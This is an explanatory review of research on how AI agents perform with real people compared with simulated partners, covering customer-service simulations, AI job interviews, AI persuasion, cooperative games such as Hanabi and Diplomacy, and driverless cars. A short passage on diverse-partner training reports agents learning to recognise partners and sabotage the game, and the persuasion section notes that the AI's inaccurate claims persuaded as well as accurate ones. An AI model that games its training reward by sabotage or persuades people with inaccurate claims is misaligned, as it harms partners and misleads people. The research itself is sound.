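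- Write short replies without pleasantries.
- Start with only the basic facts, and give other details when the agent asks or when they become relevant.
- State preferences plainly, with little hedging.
- Correct the agent's mistakes curtly, without apologising or suggesting a way forward.

| Agent | Ordinary simulated customer | More human-like customer | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
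| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 61% | 14 | 19% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 44% | 20 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 32% | 20 | 38% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 45% | 20% | 25 | 57% |

The reported drops of 19% to 57% are relative and amount to 14 to 25 percentage points. Agents that did better with ordinary simulated customers had smaller drops. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger problem-solving helps an agent deal with difficult customers. In support of this, the more human-like customers mainly made agents worse at finding the right bookings and hardly affected the accuracy of what agents told them. Agents often booked before they had all the details and then had to cancel, so an agent that is better at finding a new combination of bookings should recover more easily. This explanation is plausible but rests on only four models.

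The researchers identify withholding information as the most damaging customer behaviour overall, although short replies hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance more. Impatient customers did not lower the success rate, perhaps because they made it clear when something was wrong. Agents admitted fewer mistakes to the more human-like customers, even though they cancelled more bookings.

These drops show how much agents rely on cooperative customers, but they don't measure how much performance would fall with the public, because no real people took part. Telling a model to act like a person can also make it a less realistic customer. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini similar instructions on 50 tasks, its overall resemblance to real customers fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

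Simulated people can still be useful for comparing AI systems. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI interviewers on three research topics, with 450 real people and with simulated ones. The simulated people's traits, such as memory and willingness to share, were based on the real participants' survey answers. Across 12 measures, including how much relevant information the interviewer obtained, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.86. The correlation was lower for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). Simulated participants tended to say when a question made them uncomfortable, which prompted the interviewer to move on, while real people often kept quiet and reported their discomfort afterwards.

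A high correlation means that interviewers who score well with simulated people tend to score well with real ones. The scores themselves may differ, so a developer could use such a test to choose between two systems and still misjudge how well the chosen one will do with real people.

### AI and human workers dealing with the same people

None of these studies had a human worker deal with the same customers. An AI may do worse with people than with machines and still do better with people than a human would. For example, an agent might resolve 78% of simulated requests but only 64% of real ones. If human staff would resolve only 55% of those real requests, the company would still do better with the agent.

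*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) made the second comparison in real job interviews. A recruitment firm in the Philippines randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent that identified itself as AI, or a choice between the two. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 67,056 applications entered the experiment, and 53,660 of them went directly to the AI or a human. The AI and the human recruiters followed the same interview guide and could ask their own follow-up questions. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

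Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave them higher scores, so they may have judged those applicants more leniently. Leniency alone should have led to weaker hires, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed after a month. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in productivity. They attribute the gain to the AI's consistency. It covered more of the required topics while still responding to each applicant, and the quality of human interviews varied more.

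About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI's interviews had technical faults. Applicants found the AI less natural than human recruiters, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.30% against 5.98%). When given the choice, 78% chose the AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, so the savings are less certain.

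AI can do worse than the people it replaces in conversation. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and others in which AI was less effective than people at debt collection calls.

AI systems were more persuasive than people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved these ratings, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

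| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for their research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

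The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so success at this task does not mean the AI served participants well.

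The researchers also tested whether the AI could raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so canvassers might do better face to face. The effects faded over time. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes was 1.9 points and the human persuaders' was 0.4, and after about four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on new donations.

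No study here measured all three of the scores needed to make both comparisons.

| Study and measure | AI with simulated people | AI with real people | Human with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues, tasks completed (US) | 50.0% | 45.2% | not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues, tasks completed | up to 77.8% | 63.6% | not tested |
| Jabarian and Henkel, job offers | not tested | 9.73% | 8.70% |
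| Hackenburg and colleagues, extra donation | not tested | 21.3p | 6.6p |

The first column also covers only machines that imitate people. When an agent deals with another company's agent, as in an automated market, the other agent need not write like a customer.

### How people treat a machine partner

People may also behave differently because they know or believe that their partner is a machine. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 that compared people's responses to a machine and to a human. The machines included chatbots, virtual characters and robots, and each performed its task about as well as the human partner. A negative g means the response was weaker towards the machine.

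| Response | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding to moral standards | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Trusting the partner, as shown by actions | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
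| Person's own task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

People were less generous towards machines than towards humans, felt less guilt about treating machines badly and thought them less competent. But they disclosed about as much about themselves to machines and did their own tasks equally well. A machine may therefore get less from people than a human would when it depends on their goodwill, for example when dividing money, but perhaps not when it mainly needs their information or effort.

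Because the partners were equally capable, these results separate the effect of having a machine partner from the effect of having a bad one. They suggest that service agents do worse with real customers mainly because they handle short or incomplete messages badly, not because customers make less effort with a machine. This inference is uncertain, since most of the studies predate current AI systems. In some of them, a hidden person controlled the machine, so participants were responding to human behaviour they believed came from a machine.

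## Cooperative games: agents trained with machines and paired with people

Human and machine partners are easier to compare in games than in customer service, because the same agent can play with a copy of itself, a separately trained agent and a person under the same rules and scoring. Most game-playing agents learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Cross-play pairs an agent with a separately trained one that it did not train with. This helps show how much of an agent's trouble with people comes from having an unfamiliar partner, rather than from the partner being human.

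### Mistakes by opponents and by partners

Self-play has produced agents that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker without practising against people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that this works because those games are competitive. They compared two small games in which the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

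- **The human is an opponent.** If the agent goes right, the human can hold it to 3 points by going left. Going left would let the human hold it to fewer, so the agent goes right and expects 3. If the human then goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7.
- **The human is a partner with the same score.** The best result, 8 points, requires the agent to go left and the human to go right. The agent goes left and expects 8. If the human goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

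An agent's score is u(a, b) when it does a and the human does b. Against an opponent, the agent plans for max_a min_b u(a, b), the best score it can guarantee, because any reply other than the most damaging one gives it at least as much. With a partner, it plans for max_a max_b u(a, b), which assumes the most helpful reply, so its score can only stay the same or fall if the human does something else.

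Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that self-play also corrects weaknesses better in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In a competitive game, each copy of the agent gains by finding situations that the other handles badly, so training keeps exposing them. In a cooperative game, both copies lose points in such situations, so they learn to avoid them and get no practice in handling them, even though a new partner may lead the agent into one.

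### Overcooked and the model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They used five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and a divided one where neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

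1. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and split the recordings in half.
2. They trained a model to imitate the people in each half. They used one model for training agents and kept the other as a stand-in for a person in tests.
3. They trained some agents by self-play and others with a population of agents, all without human data.
4. They trained another agent with the first human model as its partner.
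5. They paired each agent with the stand-in and compared the scores.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the stand-in they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

The stand-in was a weaker cook than a copy of the agent, so the self-play agents' scores were bound to drop somewhat. To estimate the best score possible with the stand-in, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with it. The self-play agents scored well below this estimate, so the stand-in's lower skill explains only part of the drop.

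The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the agents trained without human data, and in the other two it scored about the same as the better of them. The overall difference was statistically significant, but smaller than when the agents played with the stand-in.

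One likely reason is that people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone was in the way. People learned to step aside, but the stand-in couldn't learn. The human model was also worse at predicting real people than at predicting the stand-in, which reduced the benefit of training agents with that model. Tests with simulated people can therefore err in either direction. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' experiment made chatbots look better than they were with real people, while the simulated cook made self-play agents look worse.

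Carroll and colleagues also described how the self-play agents failed. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually played as if everyone would move in the same direction, and they kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

### Hanabi and private conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build five stacks, one of each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hint tokens are limited, and the third wrong play ends the game.

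Because hints are scarce, experienced players read more into them than their literal content. For example, a hint that points to a single card often means the card can be played now. Shared habits like this are called conventions. Agents trained by self-play also develop conventions, but theirs can be arbitrary. In Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, one agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took it to mean "play your second card".

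Hu and colleagues measured how one self-play agent did with three kinds of partner.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 23.99 |
| Agents that differed only in the random seed used in training | 20.99 |
| People | 9.15 |

The people were 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. They and the agent lost all three lives in 85% of games.

About a fifth of the agent's 14.84-point drop (3 points) came before any person was involved. The other 11.84 points don't measure the effect of a human partner either, because agents trained by the same method are still much alike and the club members were probably weaker players than the agents.

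An unfamiliar machine can also be a poor partner. Another group of self-play agents averaged 23.97 when paired with themselves but 2.52 when paired with each other. These agents differed in network design as well as random seed, and no people were involved.

People can struggle with unfamiliar partners too. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, paired 56 anonymous players with human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The same players also played with an AI trained to stay close to human play, using about 240,000 online games.

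| Player's own level | Players | With a human expert | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 19.29 |
| All | 56 | 14.54 | 17.18 |

A game that ended in three wrong plays scored zero here but kept its points in the 2020 experiment, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The AI's overall lead of 2.6 points could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 1.5 and 1.3.

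The experts did very well with other experts, even without knowing who their partner was. The researchers suggest this is because serious players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. If so, experts can play well with a stranger who uses the same conventions. Skill also matters, since beginners would make more mistakes with any partner.

Even a small amount of human data can help. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) trained an agent to imitate 376 of his own decisions, then trained a second agent to play well with the first. In a contest with 21 people who were new to both agents, the second agent averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than a leading agent trained without human data.

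### How other-play works

Hu and colleagues (2020) explain their remedy, other-play, with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They get the lever's value if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Two copies of an agent trained together settle on one of the nine 1-point levers and score 1 every time. Agents trained separately usually settle on different levers and score nothing. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that both can single out, so they score 0.9 every time if they choose it.

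Self-play looks for the pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest average score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling of things that the rules treat as interchangeable, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine equal levers, so a habit of pulling the third one stops working. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so each agent sees them under its own random renaming during training. The agents can't learn that "blue" means "discard your first card", because one agent's blue may be the other's yellow.

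The researchers applied other-play to two versions of their self-play method. One version also trained the agent to predict which of its own cards it could play. The scores below are averages over 12 agents per method.

| Training method | With a copy | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
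| Self-play with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The best other-play agent averaged 15.75 with the board game club, compared with 9.15 for the self-play agent. It scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Agents from all four methods scored nearly the same when paired with copies of themselves, so a developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to prefer one method.

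Other-play removes only conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Two agents can still learn that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", and one pair did something like this. Other-play also ignores cues that people use. Two people facing the levers might both choose the one at the end of the row, but other-play treats position as meaningless. Other-play is better suited to machines whose designers all use the same method, such as cars from different makers, than to pairing machines with people.

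### The convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to detect communication beyond the literal content of hints. They compare how often plays fail with how often they should fail if a hint conveyed only the colour or number it names:

convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

N is the number of cards played. For each play i, p̂ᵢ is the probability of failure given the literal hints and the visible cards, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

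Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card can be played only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player counts the copies they cannot see.

| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 each | No |
| Blue 2, blue 5 | 1 each | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
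| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |

Five of the eight copies would fail, so p̂ is 62.5%. If such plays fail less often than that, the gap is positive.

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for human pairs on a Hanabi website, for people in an earlier experiment with three AI partners, and for simulated pairs of AI agents that follow hand-written rules.

| Who played the card | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap in points |
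|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents with AI partners | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

They proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey only their literal content, and the player uses only information from the game. So if the shuffle was fair and nobody had outside information, the gaps in the first two rows show that partners' choices conveyed more than their literal content.

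The gap for people with AI partners was 24.1 and 20.2 points with the two agents that chose each hint according to what they wanted the person to do, but only 6.2 points with the third, which did not reason about intent. People took similar risks with all three, but their plays failed 14.4% and 17.6% of the time with the first two agents and 34.4% of the time with the third. The difference between the third agent and the other two also appeared when the same person played with both kinds. How well people do with a machine partner therefore depends partly on how that machine communicates.

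A larger gap does not necessarily mean better play. One of the three AI partners had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays and failed on 15.4% of them. The other two almost always played cards that were certain to succeed, so their gap was zero and they hardly ever failed. In the simulated AI pairs, 81.7% of plays were also certain to succeed, so the gap on those plays had to be zero. The pairs' near-zero overall gap may therefore reflect caution as much as poor communication.

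A positive gap also does not prove that two players share a convention. A player who prefers to hint at playable cards will produce a positive gap even if their partner just plays whatever card the hint points to. The gap occurs without people too, reaching 21.7 points when agents trained to interpret hints at increasingly deep levels played with copies of themselves. The difference between 26.2 and 16.4 does not measure the effect of replacing a human partner with an AI, because the two groups played on different platforms and the website's community publishes its conventions.

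### Diplomacy, where players both cooperate and compete

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and a player usually needs temporary allies to make progress. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

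In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. In a purely competitive two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, but an agent trained specifically to exploit it beat it 90.5% of the time.

In the seven-player game, equal players would each score 14.3% on average. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another.

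| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Agent based on human games | 11.0% |
| Agent based on human games | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | Original DORA | 3.2% |

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the agent based on human games, which had ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website. DORA could not match that agent when playing among others of its kind, and the human-based agent did even worse among agents trained by DORA's method. As in Hanabi, each training run seems to have produced its own habits, and an outsider's orders did not fit them.

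Starting self-play from a model of human play does not fully solve the problem, because the agent drifts away from human habits as training continues. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore added a permanent penalty for straying from human play. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans with the adjusted score

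u(π) − λ·D_KL(π ‖ τ),

where u is the expected game score, π is the player's strategy and τ is a model trained to imitate people. D_KL measures how far the strategy's choices differ from the model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A large λ keeps play close to human habits, while a small one lets the player pursue points more freely. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of λ values, but uses a small one for itself. It can then play strongly while still expecting the others to behave much like people.

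Four agents played 200 games in total with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The ranking covers the 43 players, human and AI, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Agent trained only against the imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

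The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but these scores do not show that it is better than the best people or the third agent. DORA beat top players at the competitive version, but was roughly average when it also had to cooperate, since its 13% is close to an equal share. It did no worse among people than among DORA agents from another run, though those agents were hard opponents because they worked well with each other.

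The 2022 paper gives language as the clearest example of a convention that self-play would miss. An agent that learned to communicate by talking only with copies of itself would almost certainly not speak English. Today's language models learn from human text first, so they start with many human conventions, and the gaps measured in these games may not apply to them.

### Practice with many kinds of partner

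Training an agent to stay close to human play requires recordings of people, which many tasks lack. An agent can instead practise with many different partners. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that their human model might have helped partly because it was less predictable than a copy of the agent, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this was unlikely to be the main reason. They also suggested that self-play might work better if one agent were trained across many kitchens.

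In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained a series of Overcooked partners, each of which played well with a copy of itself but badly with the earlier partners. They then trained one agent to work with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people averaged 3.68 points with this agent, 2.08 with a self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner.

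Of the 25 people, 20 followed the self-play agent's convention more often than any other. That agent still scored lowest of the four the researchers tested, perhaps because nobody followed its convention all the time. The agent trained with varied partners had practice dealing with the exceptions.

Training can create varied partners by rewarding an agent for doing badly with earlier ones, but the agent can then learn to recognise those partners and sabotage the game. For example, one cook might leave a plate in an odd place and stop cooperating if the other doesn't pick it up. Sarkar and colleagues countered this by starting some practice from situations that other pairings had produced, so that the agent could no longer tell when sabotage would be rewarded. Lauffer and colleagues propose more generally that whatever an agent does must be the best response to at least one partner it could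 have. This rules out refusing to work, which is not the best response to any useful partner, but still allows unfamiliar ways of doing the job.

*PopGen* (2026) reports the same weakness in self-play from tests without people, which paired Overcooked agents with partners programmed to do only part of the work. When the partner filled the pots and started the cooking, the self-play agent served 5.55 soups per game. When the partner plated and served the soup but never fetched an onion, the agent put no onions in the pot and did almost nothing. Some people in Sarkar and colleagues' experiment had similarly complained that their AI partners "just stood around the onions and did nothing".

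An agent trained with more varied partners switched jobs, putting about five onions in the pot per game when paired with the partner that only plated and served. But even this agent served only 0.72 soups when its partner filled the pots without starting them, so varied training did not prepare it for every task a partner might leave undone.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens used in training, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. In the five original kitchens, the resulting agents did better than those trained with earlier methods, both when paired with separately trained agents and when paired with models of human play. This supports the idea that variety can replace some of the human data.

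### Which partners people prefer

People don't always prefer the agent that scores highest with them. Siu and colleagues (2021) compared Hanabi agents that follow hand-written rules with agents that had learned to play by trial and error. According to Fukushima and colleagues' summary, the scores were similar but people preferred the rule-based agents. This may be because people can more easily work out what a rule-based agent's hints mean.

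Scores and preferences can also agree. The agent that Sarkar and colleagues trained with varied partners got both the highest score and the best ratings from the people who played with it. In the Diplomacy tournament, three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

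## Automated cars among human drivers and among each other

Drivers coordinate with strangers at every junction, mostly by following shared rules and signals. Automated cars can follow the same rules or use a faster system that people cannot join. The evidence cited here for a faster system comes from simulation, while driverless taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles among people.

### An intersection that takes reservations

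Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, simulated an intersection where each car reserves its crossing by radio.

1. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its size, its direction, and how quickly it can accelerate and brake.
2. A program at the intersection divides the junction into a grid of small squares. It simulates the car's path to find which squares the car would occupy at each moment.
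3. If those squares are free at those times, the program reserves them and tells the car how to accelerate. Otherwise it refuses the request.
4. A refused car slows down and tries again. No car may enter without a reservation.

With reservations, cars from every direction can cross an intersection at once, narrowly missing each other. When all the cars were automated, the intersection added at most 0.35 seconds to the average journey. At best, reservations cut delay about a hundredfold compared with traffic lights. The system uses a standard set of messages, so cars from different makers could use it without knowing how each other's software works. The separately trained Hanabi agents, by contrast, had only private conventions and misread each other's hints.

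Human drivers can't send these requests or arrive at an exact moment and speed. At an intersection that took only reservations, they would never be allowed to cross. Dresner and Stone therefore kept traffic lights for people and let automated cars cross on red if they had a reservation. Whenever a lane has a green light, the program must keep clear every square that a driver from that lane might use, even if nobody is coming.

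| Share of human drivers | Who gets a green light | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Average delay of 0.35 seconds or less |
| 1% to 5% | One lane at a time | Much less delay than with ordinary lights |
| 10% to 50% | One direction at a time | Somewhat less delay than with ordinary lights |
| 100% | One direction at a time | Same as ordinary lights |

Most of the gain therefore appears only when human drivers have become rare. Even when only 5% of drivers were human, they waited much longer than the average car, and in light traffic they waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights. The tests simulated human drivers with simple programs that obeyed the lights, and included no pedestrians or cyclists.

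The system's efficiency creates a safety problem too. Inside the junction, cars have to ignore most of what their sensors detect, because a planned near miss looks like a coming collision. Dresner and Stone made one car stop dead with the safety measures turned off. At a junction with six lanes in each direction, more than 70 vehicles crashed before the pile-up slowed. With the safety measures on, the program stopped granting reservations and warned the other cars, and usually only one or two vehicles crashed. This result assumes the program learns of the first crash immediately. Pile-ups were smaller when 5% of drivers were human, but those tests had only a third as much traffic.

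### One automated car among twenty human drivers

Automated cars can also improve traffic without agreement from the drivers around them. On a crowded road, slight braking can grow into a wave of stopping and starting that travels backwards through the traffic. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, produced such waves with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap. Once a wave appeared, one car began to drive differently.

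That car tried to travel at the average speed of the traffic. A gap opened when the car ahead sped away and closed again when it braked, so the controlled car covered the same distance with less braking of its own. In one version, an observer set the target speed, and the computer began to slow below it when the gap ahead was shorter than

6 + c² metres,

where c is the speed, in metres per second, at which the gap was closing. A car gaining on the one ahead at 3 metres per second would start to slow at 15 metres. In another version, the computer used its own average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, as the target. The researchers also had a trained person drive at a speed set by an observer.

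| Who controlled the car's speed | Variation in traffic speed, before and after (m/s) | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, target from observer | 3.31 to 0.64 | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained person, target from observer | 2.36 to 1.19 | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Computer, target from its own average | 3.85 to 1.74 | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The trained person kept traffic steadier than the computer that set its own target. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from the driving style, which people can learn, though few would keep it up every rush hour.

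The table shows the best period of a single run for each arrangement, so the typical benefit may be smaller. The benefit also depended on the target speed, and a wave returned when the observer raised it to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could go. The track had a single lane, so other drivers could not move into the gap as they could on a highway.

A later test was part of an experiment with 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed and differences in speed between vehicles. This suggests that the effect can also occur outside the track, though it is harder to measure on a highway because traffic keeps changing and a wave might have faded anyway.

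### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its own safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
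|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Peer-reviewed comparisons based on fewer miles gave similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites one in which the rate of injury crashes was 80% lower over 7.1 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports another, covering 56.7 million miles, with 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

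Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, separately compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Until federal rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report even minor contacts involving automated cars, while people leave many crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

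Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, human drivers would have two or three crashes over that distance.

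Teoh and colleagues' 35% figure for San Francisco is harder to explain, since Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and different years. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. If the taxis spend more time on dense, dangerous streets, the 35% figure probably understates their advantage.

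Injuries may also have fallen partly because many driverless cars were empty. Jang found that nobody was inside the driverless car in 52.1% of its crashes. Among the more serious crashes Jang compared, 65.6% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28.1% of those with driverless cars. The share was 43.8% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Empty cars don't explain the equally large fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

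These comparisons use the average human driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver, and the company says no suitable mileage data exist for such drivers. The taxis can also request information from remote human staff in unusual situations. The results provide little evidence about driving in snow or on freeways, and Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

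### Which crashes remain and who hits whom

Waymo has almost eliminated some kinds of injury crash but only halved others. The table compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
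| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. In most of them, the other vehicle probably hit Waymo's car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

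Jang compared how often driverless cars rear-end other vehicles with how often they are rear-ended, using crashes from every company that reports to the federal government. Among human drivers as a group, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1, because each rear-end crash has one of each. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about 12 crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 in which they were hit from behind. Dividing the percentages from Teoh and colleagues (9% by 60%) gives a similar ratio, 0.15, though the two studies draw on many of the same crash reports.

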